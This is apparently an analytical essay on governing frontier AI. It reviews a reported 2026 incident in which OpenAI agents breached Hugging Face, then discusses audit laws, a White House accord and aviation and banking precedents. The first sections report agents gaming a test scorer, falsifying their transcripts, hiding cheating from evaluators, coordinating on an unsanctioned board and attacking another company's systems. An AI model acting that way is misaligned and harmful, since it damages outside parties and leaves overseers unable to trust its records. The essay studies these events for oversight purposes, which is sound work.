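OpenAI knew more than anyone else about how these models were built, but this didn't help it notice the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access, but in early July the leaders of its incident response still didn't understand why the board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it's easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened.

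### Three outsiders and six days

In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check its understanding of what the models had done. But its final report doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike checked.

The more independent examination came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI asked them to do it, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The team, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

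OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. OpenAI added one of these, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the bad behaviour. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

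| What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|
| Over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board | Messages from before OpenAI rebuilt the system on 6 July |
| About 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning | Transcripts from training or from the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
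| GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved | The internal research model that did most of the attacking |

OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it. The precaution was sensible, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the test to see whether the model would do the same again.

The investigators had to work out for themselves how much they were missing. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and provided a much fuller set, with which they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent.

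The fuller records changed the investigators' findings. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team was equally skilled on all three visits, so this is good evidence that expertise can't replace access. It also supports giving investigators a way to measure what is missing, because a company may hand over incomplete records without meaning to mislead.

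Three people could not have read the material themselves. If the average transcript was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300, and the true average was probably higher. So the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, and the copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The copies also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events.

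About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model the investigators used to analyze the breach. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. OpenAI had to remove the model's cyber filters and raise its usage limits before the team could work efficiently. A government team would need similar help from OpenAI, or a capable model from another company.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private report had over 100. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone. METR says the text notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also admits that, like UK AISI, it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that this affected some judgement calls during editing.

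By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board chooses its own investigators and takes charge of the flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts but don't write the conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR had said a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months.

### What the investigators counted and what they inferred

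The evidence for the main findings gets weaker further down this table:

| Finding | How the investigators reached it |
|---|---|
| Agents posted over 70,000 messages and files | They counted entries copied from the message board |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | They had a search of transcripts for the board's location |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | An AI model classified the transcripts, and counted preparations such as looking for exposed logins |
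| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries | An AI model found them, but it missed some other cases |
| Most attackers mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | An AI model classified the written reasoning of 100 agents |

The investigators therefore have strong evidence for the size of the message board and fairly strong evidence for the number of attackers. They also found that many agents had written that the attack was outside their task, and a few had raised ethical doubts. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six cases, and none did so.

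An agent's "motive" here means the reasons it writes down while working. The investigators concluded from these reasons that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn about the *scorer*, the program that grades the test. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

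OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) interpreted Hugging Face's July report similarly, saying the agents were searching the company's datasets for answers. METR's figures are consistent with both views. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators hadn't had time to check these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. They were less cautious when they told Forlini that learning to trick the scorer was "the main reason" for the attack.

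METR's account seems more likely, because an agent that can already produce the right flag has little use for someone else's solution. OpenAI also partly supports it, reporting that the models tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator. The difference matters for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop an agent that already has the flag and is trying to fool the scorer.

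The reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents managed to falsify the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had altered the recorded output or run a different command from the one shown. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains the apparent conflict. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

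All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. Still, a future investigator needs to know which record to trust. The reports differ even on how many working Hugging Face logins one agent found. OpenAI writes that the agent found 14, and METR writes that it quickly found two, though METR may have counted only the first ones.

### Why the models behaved this way

OpenAI looked at the models' training to find out why they had become willing to break into another company, which the agents' stated reasons don't explain. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. More serious forms of unauthorised communication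 between agents also rose sharply.

Impossible tasks made things worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

This is plausible, and the pattern with unsolved tasks is striking. But only OpenAI had the training records, and it had excluded this question from the outside investigation. Its explanation also covers only what the model did and which actions earned rewards. The report describes no attempt to trace the decision to attack through the model's internal workings, so even OpenAI's published explanation is incomplete.

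Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR's outside report doesn't include the full instructions either, but METR confirmed that the agents were told to use only the intended weakness, which rules out the excuse that nobody had mentioned the limits.

### What governments contributed

OpenAI's report names no government body among those that helped it investigate. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the breach can't have been the original reason for it.

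Both inquiries came too late to inform the August reports. They could still be useful, because Congress and the commission can demand documents and testimony that METR could only request. For example, they could ask who knew about the message board in May, and why staff let the run continue on 27 June. A good lawyer with access to internal messages might answer those questions better than an AI researcher with transcripts.

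The clearest technical contribution by a public institute was about incidents other than the breach. METR cites a UK AISI report on unauthorised behaviour by agents during cyber testing as evidence that other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards. OpenAI's terms had excluded the question of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. A government institute that runs its own tests could help answer that question without seeing OpenAI's records.

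The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, even though a model can attack someone else's computers without ever being on sale. The research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents was never meant for release, while GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available. The Commission's new powers therefore give it a much stronger basis for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the research model, which did most of the damage.

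### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, when OpenAI disclosed it. Until then, the government couldn't investigate what the agent had seen or warn anyone affected, however good its experts were.

A larger security staff might have noticed that someone had opened the files. But a server's records often show only where a request came from, and the agents in the July attack had routed some of their requests through other companies' services. Hugging Face noticed its intruders but still needed OpenAI's records to confirm who they were. To find out why an agent opened a Medicare file, Australian officials would need its transcript, which they can't ask for unless they know there has been an incident.

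A legal duty to report such incidents quickly would reduce this dependence, whether or not the government hired more AI experts. The duty would work only if the company noticed the incident. In July, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

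## Laws that hand the checking to private auditors

Britain hired its own experts, and the European Union gave a small staff strong legal powers. A government can also require AI companies to hire and pay outside auditors. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require this of frontier developers. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September. At the end of that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that also provides for outside audits.

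A state that relies on private auditors needs fewer AI specialists of its own. It still needs enough auditors who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies they examine. It also needs a way to tell good auditors from bad ones.

### What the laws and the accord require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers to undergo audits. The two California laws, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* and *AB 1405* (both 2026), regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

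| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes an audit | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Any developer that chooses to | The six companies that signed |
| What the auditor examines | Whether the developer obeys the law's rules on safety plans and public reports | Internal controls needed to comply with state law; designated organisations can also assess a model's risks | Whether the company's own controls and monitoring work |
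| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | From 2029, only registered auditors may do compliance audits | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The client, whatever the result | Not specified |
| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary | None | None specified |
| After a bad report | Publication with redactions, and possibly a lawsuit | The client receives the report and needn't publish it | A committee of the company's board oversees repairs |

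Illinois counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times what DeepMind used to train Gopher. This leaves out some very capable models, such as DeepSeek's V3, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3% of the threshold.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

From January 2028, a covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects unreleased weights. Each year an auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements.

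If a company promises in its framework that virologists will grade a model's answers to 200 questions before each release, an auditor can establish from contracts and test records whether they did. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 200 questions are enough to reveal a dangerous model, which is harder to determine. This makes the audits easier to staff, because an auditor needs only enough interactional expertise to know which records should exist. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their processes operate as intended, though such processes can still miss a danger.

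The auditor has a broad right of access, including to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for the auditor to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers presumably expected officials to see some, but the Act gives officials no explicit right to one.

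The developer doesn't have to accept the auditor's recommendations or withdraw its model. If it has broken its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. An audit could easily cost as much, since eight auditors working for three months at $500,000 a year each would cost $1 million. A developer might therefore save nothing by obeying the law the first time, though most companies would still want to avoid a public lawsuit over AI safety.

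The Illinois bill's rules on who may audit are stricter than they were in an earlier draft. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in that draft to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then added more detailed requirements, including experience of employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. Someone without that knowledge could still qualify by having run a firm that hired such people.

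### California's voluntary system

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to work out how to designate *independent verification organisations*, which assess the risks of AI models. It must consider whether an applicant has the necessary technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California will therefore rely on experts to help it decide who is qualified to assess AI models, though including engineers from rival companies should make it harder for one company to shape the rules in its own favour.

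The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system voluntary and flexible, and presents it as a response to a federal government that is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Earlier versions offered developers a stronger reason to take part. In one, a company could use a model's certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm the model had caused. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence for the court to consider. This gives developers less to gain from an audit, but it also means that a careless auditor can't shield them from liability.

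The legislature also dropped a plan for a specialised commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one based on emerging best practice. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency with many other responsibilities.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors by 2029. To join, an auditor submits a description of its services, qualifications and procedures, but doesn't have to pass a test. The law bars people from auditing their own work, or from auditing a company if, in the previous 12 months, they had an important role there in the subject of the audit. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one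 during the audit.

Auditors must also report any important gaps in their evidence or access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed how valuable such information can be. But under California's rules, only the client is sure to see it.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

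The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which has an outsider assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could approve controls that are reliable but too weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. A draft federal bill would go further by having CAISI license auditors, though Transformer reports that developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

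Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei proposed this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could learn things that an annual auditor would find out too late. At OpenAI, for example, an evaluator might have heard about the agents' message board in May and asked why nobody had shut it down, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. American banking supervisors already station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and have its legal powers. Evaluators invited by a company could lose their place if they annoy it, and may come to see its staff as colleagues. Their value will depend on whether they can choose what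 to examine and can publish their findings or report them to a regulator without the company's permission.

### How many auditors there are

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to considerably reduce the number of qualified auditors in the short term. Ordinary auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

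Some of the likely candidates are already well known. The funding figures and approximate staff numbers below are from 2024 and 2025, so some of these organisations have probably grown.

| Organisation | Relevant skill | Size or funding | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing what AI agents can do on their own | About 30 staff; $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme | Relies on developers' goodwill for access |
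| Apollo Research | Testing for deception | About 20 staff | Has tested models for the developers it would audit |
| Irregular | Testing cyber abilities | $80 million from investors | Has OpenAI and Anthropic as clients |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | $50 million from investors | Anthropic is one of the investors |
| EY | Auditing accounts and internal controls | About 400,000 staff | Few specialists in frontier models; audits the accounts of Google's parent company and Meta |

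The independence rules can quickly shrink the pool of auditors. Illinois bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic presumably couldn't hire Goodfire while it owns part of Goodfire. The Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether other benefits count. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* draws attention to one such benefit, the $400,000 in free model use that OpenAI gave METR for its investigation.

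The four specialist organisations, together with similar ones such as Redwood Research, probably have between 100 and 200 technical staff, though this is only a guess. If ten developers come under the Illinois law and each compliance audit takes eight people three months, the audits would need the equivalent of 20 full-time workers a year. Accounting firms could provide many of them, as they did for the first audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. They seem interested in the new market. For example, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives EY's advice to company boards.

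Testing the models would take far more work. If the same ten developers each released four major models a year, and ten specialists spent two months on each, the tests would occupy about 67 people full-time. That could be a third to two-thirds of the staff at the specialist organisations, who also have their own research to do. There are probably enough people to check whether developers keep their promises, but not enough to examine every major model thoroughly.

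### One auditor, several customers

With so few specialists, a developer might well use the same firm for its Illinois audit and for the outside assessment under the accord. The European Commission could then hire people from that firm to evaluate the same developer's models, if satisfied that they were independent. This would save money and spare the developer from explaining its systems three times. Illinois even encourages some sharing, because it lets a developer comply by meeting state-approved equivalent federal rules, if any ever exist.

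Three approvals from one firm can be mistaken for three independent checks. If three auditors each had a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. If one auditor wrote all three reports using the same tests, the chance of the fault being missed in all three would still be about 30%. Staff who move between developers, auditors and government bodies can create a milder version of this problem, because they may have learned to look for the same faults.

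According to DLA Piper (2026), the state laws are creating a de facto national standard for transparency. That would be convenient for developers, but everyone who follows the standard may miss the same problems. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to change auditors every few years and having a second firm repeat some of the tests.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

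Aviation regulators have used private expertise for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify that a new American airliner is safe, but it lets approved people at the manufacturer do much of the work on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Until the 2000s, the FAA generally appointed these delegates, and they reported to its engineers. A system the FAA introduced in 2005 let manufacturers choose their own delegates, who reported to company managers. By the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates.

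The FAA also delegated more of the work while Boeing was developing the aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020), in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far.

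According to the inspector general, Boeing didn't submit certification documents explaining this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't. The FAA had people who could have understood the danger, but those who needed the information didn't have it.

Other inquiries looked at why the delegates hadn't prevented this. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House transportation committee, 2020) described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Four delegates knew about the test, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they had experienced possible undue pressure. A panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators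 also found signs of such pressure, and concluded that the FAA didn't understand MCAS adequately.

The inquiries didn't all condemn delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound, though it recommended improvements. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

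- The FAA has to approve individual delegates at the makers of large airliners, and assign its own advisers to them.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check the assumptions behind a critical new design feature before it can delegate the work on it.
- Companies may not interfere with delegates' work, and employees who report problems have more protection.

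In February 2024, an expert panel set up under this law found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against its delegates. The company still had influence over their pay.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking regulators made a similar bargain in the 2004 agreement known as Basel II. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Basel II let large banks use their own models to calculate how much of this money they needed, once a supervisor had approved the models.

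If a bank lends €100 million at average risk, the basic 8% rule requires it to put up €8 million of its own funds. If the bank's model rates the loans as half as risky, the requirement falls to €4 million. The bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, but it saves money whenever its model underestimates the risk.

*Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (Basel Committee, 2013) compared how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. The differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. In 2017 the Basel Committee limited the benefit a bank could get from its models by requiring its total risk figure to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. A bank whose loans were all like those in the example would therefore need at least €5.8 million of capital. Supervisors can apply this limit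 without finding the mistake in any particular model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI regulators rely on developers' knowledge in a similar way. A company employee decides which facts matter, and an outsider can't easily ask about a change that nobody has mentioned. An auditor who checks once a year could therefore miss an important change to a model, as the FAA's engineers missed the change to MCAS. Developers also change their products far more often than Boeing does.

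Illinois has the better arrangement in one respect, because it requires an outside auditor, whereas Boeing's delegates were Boeing employees. The delegates were more like the internal teams in the White House accord, whose members will still depend on the company for their salaries and promotions.

The comparison fails mainly because aircraft engineering is a mature science. An engineer can calculate how a given tail movement will affect an aircraft, then check the answer in a simulator and in flight. Thousands of people at airlines, universities, NASA and foreign regulators can judge the work. Once investigators had the flight data and Boeing's documents, they could explain in detail how the software had contributed to the crashes. AI auditors have no comparable theory for predicting which change inside a model will make it dangerous, so they might still be uncertain even after full disclosure.

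Bank supervisors can also compare a model's predictions with the thousands of defaults that happen every year, and AI regulators mostly lack evidence like this. The catastrophes in the Illinois law involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and regulators can't let enough of those happen to check the auditors' forecasts.

### Faster hiring, but a client to please

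Supporters of private audits can point to the trouble governments have had hiring and keeping experts. A private firm can offer higher salaries, pass the cost on to developers, and add staff when several models come out at once, all without waiting for a legislature to approve a budget. Politicians may also find it harder to interfere with a private firm. The White House removed the director of CAISI after four days, but it would have more difficulty removing an auditor that a company had hired under Illinois law.

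The main objection is that auditors want their clients to hire them again. Illinois and California forbid companies from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Financial auditors have long had this problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

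Better evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

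AI regulators could copy most of this. Illinois already charges covered developers for the cost of administering its law, so lawmakers could have the state collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Checking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second person with the right equipment could measure the same chimney. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a regulator can require transparency without being able to tell whether it has received it. An attorney general reading a favourable, redacted audit report would be in that position.

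Illinois could partly solve this by repeating a sample of each auditor's work and testing auditors on models with planted faults. The state would need a few technical staff of its own, or help from a body such as CAISI, but far fewer people than it would need to do every audit itself.
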